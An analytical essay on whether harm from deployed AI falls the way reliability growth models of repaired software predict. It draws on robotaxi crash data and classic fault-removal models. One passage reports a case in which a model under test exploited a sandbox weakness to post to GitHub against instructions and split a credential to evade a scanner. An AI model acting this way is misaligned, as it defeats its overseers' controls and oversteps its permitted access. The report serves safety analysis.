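# Will Harm Rates from Deployed AI Fall Along Reliability Growth Curves?

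## The claim, and the quantities needed to test it

People who build, fund or write about artificial intelligence often predict that a new system's first day in use will be its worst. They reason that every failure shows the developers something to repair, that a repair reaches every copy of the software at once, and that the system therefore does less harm the longer it runs. Reliability engineering, which studies how often things fail and why, has models of how repairs make failures rarer, and we can check whether AI systems in use meet the assumptions of those models. But people use this prediction to mean at least three different things, and the number of harmful events can rise while each use becomes safer, so the check has to start with definitions.

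The plainest version of the claim comes from writing about robotaxis (driverless taxis). Dave Epstein, who teaches ethics at Boston University's business school, described a San Francisco ride in a November 2024 article for the school's site, Insights@Questrom. He offered a "saying" about all of today's AI technologies, "it is now the worst it will ever be". His reason was that every accident and every questionable response goes back into the learning algorithms, and the next update improves the whole fleet, whereas a human driver's experience improves one driver.

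The next month Hunter Walk (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars are (a) magical, (b) ready*, applied the idea to safety. Walk, an early investor in the robotaxi company Cruise, cited a study by Waymo, another robotaxi company, and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Walk called this a low point for safety and wrote that "it'll only get safer", partly because the software will improve and partly because self-driving cars will make up more of the traffic and can communicate with one another. The second reason depends on driving conditions becoming easier, not on repairs to the software. The insurance figures can't test Walk's prediction, because a robotaxi could crash a tenth as often as a person while its crash rate was rising, and the figures compare robotaxis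 with people over only one stretch of driving.

Elsewhere the line is usually about ability. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in an interview on Lenny's Podcast, *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025), that today's model is "the worst AI model you will ever use". The show notes tie the remark to rising capability, falling cost and a shorter wait between models, not to harm. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has a nearly identical version, which NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, reported as part of a set of four scenarios. Mollick considered the scenario in which today's AI is the best anyone will ever use the least likely. Both may well be right about ability, but that would not show that harm will fall, since people give a more capable system harder jobs and more freedom to act.

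The common wordings also differ in strength. If a system's first day is its worst, harm can still rise later, as long as it never exceeds the first day's level. If the system is "now" the worst it will ever be, and that is true on any date, harm can never rise, even for a week. A system that improves for a year and then loses half the gain to a bad update meets the first standard but not the second. Few people who use the line probably mean it so strictly, so a fair test is whether harm trends downward over long stretches of use.

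### Three readings of the claim

The claim may be about a single system that stays in service while its developers fix failures as they occur and its operating conditions (its users, places, inputs and tasks) stay roughly the same. This reading is closest to Epstein's argument about fleet learning. Testing it requires a log of the system's failures and a record of how much the system was used. For robotaxis, a researcher could track crashes per mile in one city, on the same kinds of road, year after year. If the company then opens in a new city and pools the data, the combined rate is no longer a clean test of this reading.

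Weil's remark concerns a product line across versions. A new model is often a newly trained system that lacks some of its predecessor's defects and has others of its own. Evidence for this reading comes from running the same test on each version, or from field records that note which version was running. The distinction between this reading and the single-system reading is partly a matter of convention. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat any software or policy change as a repair, which keeps all the failures on one continuing curve. They also warn that evidence about a system can expire when the model, its tools or its reference documents change, which is a reason to begin a new curve. The same record can look like one long decline or a series of separate curves, depending on which approach the analyst chooses.

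A third group of people mean the total harm from all deployed AI. A government or an insurer ends up paying for this total, which depends on how much AI the world uses as well as on how safe each system is. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, considers total harm in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*. He expects each tenfold growth in a fleet to turn more quirks into real problems, and advises readers to ask of any incident whether it will recur when the fleet is 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger. He thinks it almost always will, and more often. Part of this is arithmetic, since ten times the miles at the same rate bring ten times the events. The rest is a claim about rare situations that a small fleet never meets. Both are consistent with a fall in crashes per mile for a given system on familiar streets.

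The readings can even conflict. Brad Templeton's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* describes the self-driving car as a life-saving technology that improves faster the more risk its developers take. If so, a company that drives more miles early, while its crash rate is still high, will lower that rate faster but cause more total harm in those years.

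Evidence for one reading of the claim therefore does not carry over to the others. Falling crash rates for one robotaxi service cannot show that AI as a whole will do less damage, and a growing list of AI incidents in the news does not refute the claim that a particular system gets safer as its faults are fixed.

### Counts, rates and severity

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure occurs when a fault produces wrong behavior. The engineering software company PTC calls a failure an event and a fault a state in its reliability manual, and notes that its concept of failure does not apply to software-only items. This exclusion makes sense because a pump becomes faulty when it breaks and stays faulty until someone repairs it, whereas a program can ship with a fault, run correctly for months, fail when an unusual input reaches the fault, and then run correctly again with the fault still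 in place.

For AI systems, somebody also has to decide what counts as wrong behavior. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable conduct during a task as well as wrong results. Under their definition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) has failed if it reaches the right answer through an unauthorized action. They consider an agent to have behaved reliably if it detects that it lacks the information to continue and hands the task to a person.

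Failures and harms overlap but are not the same. Koopman describes a Waymo car, with a passenger inside, that could not handle a road closure near a grass fire, so a police officer had to get in and move it. That was certainly a failure, but whether it was a harmful event depends on whether one counts the loss of an officer's time during a fire as harm. Harm can also occur without a failure, as when a swindler gets a fluent letter from a writing assistant that is working as intended. A developer could fix every fault that engineers recognize without reducing this kind of harm.

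Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls (the occasions on which an AI agent operates another piece of software). The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, and severity is how bad one event is. Total harm is then a product:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm rate} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{average severity}$$

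Suppose an AI assistant causes 100 harmful events over 10 million tasks in its first year, and 200 over 40 million tasks in its second. The harm rate has halved, from 10 per million tasks to 5. A newspaper could correctly report that incidents have doubled, and the company could correctly report that its product is twice as safe to use. If the average event is as bad as before, total harm has doubled. For total harm to fall while use quadruples, the harm rate would have to drop by more than three quarters, unless events also became less severe.

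Average severity is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. Pan and colleagues, who estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, observe that severity is commonly heavy-tailed for AI agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. One event can therefore outweigh thousands of others, and a long record of small mishaps gives little idea of the average.

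The trend also depends on the unit of exposure. If an AI agent fails 10 times in 1,000 one-hour tasks, and a later version fails 20 times in 1,000 four-hour tasks, the failure rate has doubled per task but halved per hour of work. Both figures are correct, but a trend is meaningful only if the unit stays the same and is related to the opportunities for harm.

Real records show how misleading a count can be. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California, covering December 2017 to November 2019. The reports recorded disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, rather than crashes.

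| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most events and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many events but seven times the rate, because its cars had driven a little under 100,000 miles, compared with about 2.7 million for Waymo's.

For human driving, the exposure is well known, and both the count and the rate of harm are routinely reported. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, cites the US road safety agency's figures of 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. These imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. National mileage changes slowly, so the count and the rate usually change by similar proportions from one year to the next. Robotaxi mileage changes quickly. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were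 driving over 4 million miles a week, and its running total through that month was 220.6 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. A year at the March pace would add more than 200 million miles, so the number of crashes since launch would nearly double even if the danger per mile did not change.

A rate also depends on which events are counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute included only crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police, so a robotaxi blocking a fire truck, one of Koopman's complaints, is not counted.

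### The bathtub curve and failure intensity

The best-known picture in reliability engineering is the bathtub curve, a graph of how likely an item is to fail at each age. It starts high, falls through a period of early failures, runs flat through a long middle period in which failures come at random, and climbs again as parts wear out. The left-hand side looks like a drawing of the first-day claim. It is a poor guide to repaired software all the same, because the quantity on its vertical axis is the hazard rate. USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, defines this as the chance that an item fails in the next unit of time, given that it has survived so far. In symbols,

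$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)}$$

where R(t) is the probability of surviving to age t and f(t) is the rate at which that probability is shrinking.

A hazard rate can fall without anything getting better. Take 1,000 electronic parts, of which 100 have a manufacturing flaw. Each flawed part has a 50% chance of failing in any month, and each sound part a 1% chance. In the first month about 59 parts fail, or 5.9%. The failure rate among parts still working falls to about 3.6% in the second month and about 1.2% in the sixth. It falls because most of the flawed parts fail early and leave mainly sound ones, even though nobody has repaired or learned anything.

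Identical copies of a program have no such weak members to weed out, because a fault in one copy is in all of them. A failure also doesn't end the program's life. The operator restarts it, the developers may fix the cause, and the same system goes on to fail again. PTC's *Failure Rate Variation with Time* presents the bathtub curve as the accepted model for items that nobody repairs, or that a repair restores to as-new condition. A software fix doesn't meet the second condition, because restoring the program to its original condition would put the fault back.

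For a system that stays in service under repair, the useful quantity is failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If N(t) is the number of failures up to cumulative exposure t, then

$$\text{failure intensity at } t = \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[N(t)]$$

If an assistant fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of work and 10 times in its next 1,000, its average failure intensity has halved, and the average gap between failures has grown from 50 hours to 100. Such a fall is called reliability growth when it comes from finding failures and repairing their causes. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, has separate entries for the hazard rate and the repair rate, which is the handbook's term for the rate at which failures occur in a repairable system. People use "failure rate" for both in everyday speech, which causes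 much of the confusion.

Some writers do apply the bathtub curve to AI. The OECD's *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the organization's AI policy site, places early failures in design and development, random failures in operation, and wear-out at the point where new data have moved beyond what the system learned in training. This scheme does not support the first-day claim, because a system would enter service with a failure rate that is already flat and can only rise later. The scheme is not quite consistent, since the post also counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned offensive after its release in 2016, as an early failure. The comparison with wear is also loose, because code does not physically wear out. When an unaltered program starts to fail more often, the cause is usually a change in what people ask of it or in the world around it. The post's suggestion that AI risks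 may produce several bathtub curves, one after another and partly overlapping, is sounder, because it allows for a new round of early failures after each major change.

Some people expect harm rates to fall, others expect them to level off or reset with each version, and others expect them to rise. They disagree about whether developers remove faults faster than updates introduce them, whether operating conditions stay stable long enough for repairs to help, and whether people who set out to misuse a system adapt faster than its defenses improve. Even if the harm rate is shown to fall, use and severity could grow faster than the rate declines.

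## The case that harm rates will fall

Developers cannot find every fault before release, so the public will run into some of them. *Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even under aggressive assumptions, the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

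People who expect harm rates to fall think that each of these encounters can lead to a lasting repair in every copy of the system. In May 2024, for example, an empty Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo traced the crash to its software, corrected the error and updated all 672 cars in its fleet.

Companies also have a reason to fix failures, which can cost them money. Pan and colleagues mention two cases. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and Deloitte Australia agreed to partly refund the government for a report that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Both companies were using AI that they had not necessarily built. Developers come under pressure only if such customers complain or leave, and the pressure is weaker still when the victim is a stranger, such as someone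 who receives a swindler's well-written letter.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case earlier, weaker systems would teach developers little about it. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so that experience with each one helps to make the next one safe. OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Adaptation can reduce harm without any repair to the software. For example, a voice generator does less damage once bank staff have learned to recognize a cloned voice.

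OpenAI still holds this view. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 for fear of misuse. Altman now considers that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he calls "one of the most important things we've figured out". He adds that it is not the company's only safety strategy. In November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

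*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one full cycle of failure and repair. OpenAI staff were trying out, under monitoring, a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions through the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split it into fragments that the scanner would not recognize.

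OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. When OpenAI published its account in July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without a serious circumvention.

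This is good evidence that use exposes failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence of a falling failure rate, because the replay covered situations that had prompted the repairs, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions or hours needed to calculate failure intensity before and after the repairs. The argument for iterative deployment is also more modest than the first-day claim. It implies that the next system will be safer than it would have been without the experience, which could be true even if that system does more harm than the current one.

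### RAND's simulation

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and her colleague David Groves at RAND, a US research institute, is the best-known attempt to quantify learning from use. It compares letting the public use self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves compared the policies with a simulation whose core is simple bookkeeping. For any one year, in outline,

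$$\text{deaths} = M\,[(1-s)\,h + s\,a]$$

where M is the number of miles that Americans drive, s is the self-driving share of those miles, h is the death rate per mile for human drivers, and a is the rate for self-driving cars. Every term can change from year to year. The user of the model decides how fast the cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how human driving changes, how safe the self-driving cars are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road receive later improvements.

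The two researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, works through a pair of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

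In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They save more lives in total because they start 20 years sooner, even though the public is slower to adopt them.

In the short term, releasing autonomous cars early saved more lives in nearly all conditions. The gain could reach thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best, it led to about the same number, when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra said that we already let new human drivers onto the road at a low standard because they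 need the practice.

These results do not show that harm rates will fall. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) states that the model does not predict the rate of change in safety, which the user enters as an input. As a rough example, suppose a country has 37,000 road deaths a year, about the US figure for 2016, and mileage and human driving stay constant. If self-driving cars cover 80% of the miles and are 90% safer than people, they prevent about 26,600 deaths a year. If they are still only 10% safer, they prevent about 3,000. The assumed improvement from 10% to 90% therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the yearly benefit.

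The simulation does show that early release can be the better policy if the cars start out safer than people and keep improving. Kalra did not recommend releasing them as soon as possible. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and put the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

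### Duffey and Saull's universal learning curve

Romney Duffey, a nuclear safety scientist, and John Saull, an aviation safety specialist, made a much broader claim in their book *Know the Risk* (2003). They gathered accident, injury and error records from aviation, shipping, railways, industry and medicine, and plotted each rate against accumulated experience instead of calendar time. They argued that the rates follow one curve. Its premise is that the rate A falls in proportion to its distance above some minimum A_m that the activity never gets below. If ε is accumulated experience and k sets the speed of learning, then

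$$\frac{dA}{d\varepsilon} = -k\,(A - A_m)$$

and the solution, for a starting rate of A₀, is

$$A(\varepsilon) = A_m + (A_0 - A_m)\,e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

Duffey and Saull put different industries on one graph by measuring experience as a fraction N* of the total in each record. They found that the excess over the minimum rate shrinks roughly as e^(−3N*), so about 22% of the excess is left halfway through a record and about 5% at the end.

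The constant of 3 depends on how much total experience each record covers. A record covering twice as much experience in the same industry, with the same speed of learning, would have a constant of 6. So we can't use the curve to predict how many miles or tasks a new technology needs before its harm rate halves. People and organizations also did most of the learning in these records, and that learning includes new laws, training and equipment as well as repairs.

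The harm rate on this curve levels off above zero. Duffey and Saull put the minimum at about one event per 200,000 hours of experience. Once an activity reaches that minimum, doubling the hours doubles the number of events.

### Models that count the remaining faults

Duffey and Saull fitted their curve to whole industries. Software engineers had started from the faults inside a single program. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the first such models in 1972. They supposed that a program begins with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and that the developers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. After i repairs the failure intensity is

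$$\phi\,(N - i)$$

Suppose a self-driving system has 100 faults, each of which would cause a failure once in 10 million miles on average. At first the system fails 10 times per million miles, or once every 100,000 miles. After 50 repairs the failure intensity has halved, to 5 per million miles. When one fault is left, the next failure is on average 10 million miles away. Every repair lowers the intensity by the same amount, but the repairs come further and further apart because the next fault takes longer to find.

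Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto replaced this staircase with a smooth curve in 1979. They let m(t) stand for the expected number of failures up to cumulative exposure t, let a be the number the system would ever have, and assumed that failures arrive in proportion to those still to come:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,(a - m)$$

Starting from m(0) = 0, this gives

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}), \qquad \text{failure intensity} = a\,b\,e^{-bt}$$

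With a = 100 and b = 0.1 per million miles, which match the example above, developers find 63 faults in the first 10 million miles, and the intensity falls from 10 to 3.7 failures per million miles. After 50 million miles they have found more than 99 faults, and the intensity is about 0.07. After 100 million miles the intensity is 0.00045, or one failure in more than 2 billion miles.

The last figure is too optimistic for most software because both models treat every fault as equally easy to find. In practice, some faults appear daily and others only when several unusual things happen together, so developers find the common ones first. Those early repairs bring most of the improvement, so a curve fitted to the early data will predict too fast a fall later.

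### Duane's line and Crow's power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a slower pattern that he had found in records of aircraft generators, a jet engine and other machinery. He divided cumulative failures by cumulative operating hours and plotted the result against the hours, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell close to a straight line that sloped downward. Such a line means that each tenfold increase in hours lowers the rate by the same percentage, whether the increase is from 100 hours to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million, so each further gain takes far more use.

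Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, turned Duane's line into a probability model in 1974. He treated failures as random events whose rate changes with exposure. The expected number up to exposure t is

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}$$

and differentiating it gives the failure intensity:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \lambda \beta t^{\beta - 1}$$

Here λ sets the scale and the growth exponent β sets the trend. If β is 1, the intensity is constant. The system is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if β is above 1. Duane's cumulative rate is N(t)/t = λt^(β−1), which is a straight line with slope β − 1 on log-log axes. The current intensity is β times the cumulative rate, so a system with β = 0.7 is now failing at 70% of its average rate to date.

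To estimate β, an analyst needs only the total exposure T and the exposures t₁, …, tₙ at which the n failures happened. The log-likelihood, which measures how well given values of λ and β explain the record, is

$$\ln L = n\ln\lambda + n\ln\beta + (\beta - 1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln t_i - \lambda T^{\beta}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λT^β = n, so the fitted curve passes through the observed total. Doing the same for β and substituting that result gives

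$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(T/t_i)}$$

If failures are spread evenly over the record, the average of ln(T/tᵢ) is about 1 and so is β. If they cluster near the start, the ratios T/tᵢ are large and β is small. Suppose an assistant fails after 100, 300, 800, 2,000 and 5,000 hours, and the record ends at 10,000 hours. The logarithms add up to 12.94, so β is 5/12.94, or 0.39. With only five failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.13 to 0.79. This is enough to conclude that the assistant improved, but not to determine how fast.

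The exponent also shows how a system can improve while its failures pile up. When cumulative exposure grows tenfold, the intensity changes by a factor of 10^(β−1) and the cumulative number of failures by a factor of 10^β:

| Growth exponent β | Intensity after ten times the exposure | Cumulative failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | unchanged | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 50% of its earlier level | 5 times as many |
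| 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.3 | 20% | 2 times as many |

At β = 0.7, then, the system fails half as often per mile, but its total failures have risen fivefold. If cumulative exposure doubles every year and β stays at 0.7, failures per mile fall by about 19% a year, but the number of failures each year rises by about 62%. For the yearly number to fall while use keeps doubling, β would have to be negative, which is impossible in the model.

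Researchers have begun to fit growth models to AI systems. Pan and colleagues fitted a simpler trend, a constant percentage change per month, to California's records of disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Disengagements per mile fell clearly at two of the four companies, by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. They fell by 2% at Waymo and rose by 1% at Zoox, but neither change was statistically significant. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as purely random failures would, and its decline looked marginally significant until the analysts allowed for this. Pan and colleagues also caution that changes in the routes or the fleet may explain some of the variation. Disengagements are also only loosely related to harm.

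### Bishop and Bloomfield's bound

All these curves require a guess about how faults differ. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield showed in 1996 that one can put an upper bound on the failure intensity without that guess.

Take one fault that causes failures at random at a rate r per mile, and suppose that developers remove it the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it has caused no failure in t miles, and so is still in the system, is e^(−rt). Its expected contribution to the failure intensity is its rate times that chance:

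$$r\,e^{-rt}$$

A very common fault contributes little after a long period of use, because developers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, and we can find it by setting the derivative with respect to r to zero:

$$e^{-rt}(1 - rt) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1}{t}$$

At that rate the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, whatever its rate, so for a system that began with N faults

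$$\text{failure intensity at } t \;\le\; \frac{N}{e\,t}$$

With 100 faults and 100 million miles, the limit is 100 / (2.718 × 100), or 0.37 failures per million miles. The failure rate would reach this limit only if every fault caused failures at a rate of exactly one per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles, developers would have found about 63 of the faults, and the other 37 would each contribute 0.01 failures per million miles, for a total of 0.37. This is about 800 times the figure from the Goel–Okumoto model for the same number of faults and miles, entirely because that model assumes the faults are all equally easy to find and fairly common.

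The bound is the strongest theoretical support for the view that harm rates will fall. It doesn't depend on a fitted trend, and it falls tenfold when exposure grows tenfold. But it requires a value for N, the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield could estimate N for a conventional program from its size and the usual number of faults per thousand lines of code. A neural network has no comparable lines to count, and it is not obvious what would count as a single fault.

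The bound can also be used to test a growth curve, because it gives the minimum number of initial faults the curve requires. Suppose a system has failed 100 times in 100 million miles and is following the power law with β = 0.7. Its current intensity is 0.7 per million miles, which is possible only if it began with at least 190 faults. After a billion miles it will have failed about 500 times, and its intensity will be 0.35 per million, which requires at least 950 initial faults. A system that stays on this curve must either have a very large number of rare faults or be gaining new ones as old ones are fixed. In either case, slow but steady improvement suggests that many more failures will follow.

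### The assumptions on which the dispute turns

Few people would dispute the algebra, and the disagreement over future harm rates is mostly about whether deployed AI systems satisfy its assumptions. The models also describe only how often failures occur, so applying their results to harm requires assuming that failures do not become more harmful on average as they become rarer.

First, somebody has to notice each failure and trace it to its cause. A car that crashes leaves a detailed log, but a person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad, and then the fault goes unfixed. Engineers can also misidentify the cause of a visible failure. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers put errors into the parts of a self-driving system that detect objects and work out the car's position. Errors in one part set off errors in others, and models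 that treated the parts as independent fitted the data worse. Outsiders can seldom check how well a company traces its failures. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public collection of reliability data, reports that industrial data of this kind are often proprietary and sensitive.

A repair must also remove the fault without adding another. Repairing an AI system may mean retraining the model, changing its policies or restricting what it may do. Retraining alters many behaviors at once, so this condition is harder to meet than when a programmer corrects one line. Pan and colleagues summarize an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered images. The classifier's accuracy could fall before it recovered.

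The models further assume that use stays the same, because the rate r in the bound belongs to a fault under particular operating conditions. A fault that appears only in snow has a rate of zero in Phoenix, and 100 million dry miles give no information about it. If the company then opens in Minneapolis, the fault acquires a new rate and, in effect, its exposure starts from zero. Zheng and colleagues show how an analyst can allow for measured differences. Each system's intensity becomes

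$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{x_i'\gamma}$$

where λ₀(t) is the common trend, xᵢ lists recorded conditions such as weather or software version, and γ holds the effect of each. With this method an analyst can separate better software from easier roads, but only for conditions that somebody recorded. The choice of t matters as well. Zheng and colleagues note that time may mean little for a chatbot, whose evaluators usually measure the share of wrong answers.

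The case also requires that nobody deliberately causes failures. In reliability growth models, failures occur at random, so a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 100 million tasks is almost harmless. Someone who wants the system to fail can search for that fault, trigger it on the next task, and tell others how to do the same. Developers may repair it afterwards, but how often ordinary users encountered it did not indicate how much damage it could do.

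Finally, the system has to stay the same. Pan and colleagues count updates as repairs, even changes that an AI system makes to itself. But they warn that such a change can weaken earlier abilities, and that a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The model that escaped its sandbox did so partly because it was more persistent than its predecessors, so their records would have been a poor guide to its behavior. If a new model brings 100 unknown faults of its own, its exposure starts again at zero, where the bound N/(e·t) sets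 no limit.

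## The case that harm rates will level off or start again with each version

Many people who accept that repairs make a system safer doubt that its failure rate will keep falling. After the first repairs, each remaining fault may cause failures so rarely that fixing it changes the rate little. Repairs can also add faults, and a new version can add many at once. If new faults arrive as fast as developers remove old ones, the failure rate levels off above zero.

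### Rare faults in IBM's software

The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published a study of nine of the company's most widely used programs. Over several years he took every failure report and traced it to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, averaged his results over the nine programs, with the faults sorted by how often each would trouble one user:

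| Average time between failures, one user | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two classes of faults that caused failures most rarely held more than 60% of the faults but accounted for about 3% of the failures, while more than half of the failures came from the two most frequently triggered classes, which held 1.4% of the faults. The programs did very different jobs, yet the rarest class held between 31% and 34% of the faults in every program. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical user was better off installing most fixes only after running into the problem.

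The table shows how this spread slows improvement in a program with 1,000 faults in Adams's proportions, if developers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. The last column shows a program that starts with the same failure rate but whose 1,000 faults all cause failures equally often.

| Years of use, all users together | Faults removed | Failures per year of use | If all faults were equally common |
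|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 46 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 191 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

With Adams's spread, the first 46 repairs prevent about five failures per year of use, and the next 145 prevent about two more. The program improves much faster at first than the one with equal faults, but after 1,000 years it fails about 100 times as often. Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs and also found that failure rates varied widely between individual faults. They concluded in *Software reliability* that this invalidated many of the popular growth models.

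Still, 1,000 years of use is not long for a popular product. A program with 1,000 full-time users gets there in a year.

A real test record also shows the slowdown. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Over that period, the system's total running time grew almost twelvefold, but its mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. This corresponds to a growth exponent β of about 0.47 in Crow's power law, so the system was still improving steadily.

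Rare faults alone can't stop improvement forever. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, describe the extreme case in which repairs would have no effect because the program has infinitely many infinitely small faults. With any finite number of faults, perfect repairs must eventually lower the failure rate, so a permanent plateau requires a supply of new faults.

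### Repairs that add faults

Suppose that each repair removes one fault and, with probability q, adds another. The expected number of faults then shrinks by 1 − q per repair. Starting from N faults, the number left after k repairs is on average

$$N - k\,(1 - q)$$

If a system starts with 100 faults and q is 0.1, about 55 are left after 50 repairs, and removing them all takes about 111 repairs, compared with 100 if every repair were perfect. Occasional bad repairs therefore slow the work only slightly. If q is 1, the system still has 100 faults after 50 repairs and after 5,000.

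The failure rate can fall even then, because a repair may replace a common fault with a rare one. If every repair to the 1,000-fault program adds a new fault from Adams's mix, the program always has 1,000 faults. A fault from that mix takes an average of about 2,230 years of use to cause a failure, so in the long run the program fails 1,000/2,230, or about 0.45, times per year of use. The rate levels off there, 95% below its starting value of 8.4.

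A repair can also make things worse. Fixing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years spares a user 0.0002 failures a year. If the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure once in 50 years, it adds 0.0002 failures a year on average, which cancels the gain. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks. They considered this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do.

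Cobb and Mills wrote that most of the failures Adams traced came from faults introduced in attempts to fix earlier failures. In the simple model, q equals the share of all faults that come from repairs, so their claim would put q above one half. But they gave no exact figure, and they were promoting a software development method that replaces debugging with logical proof.

### Why a new model is a larger change than a patch

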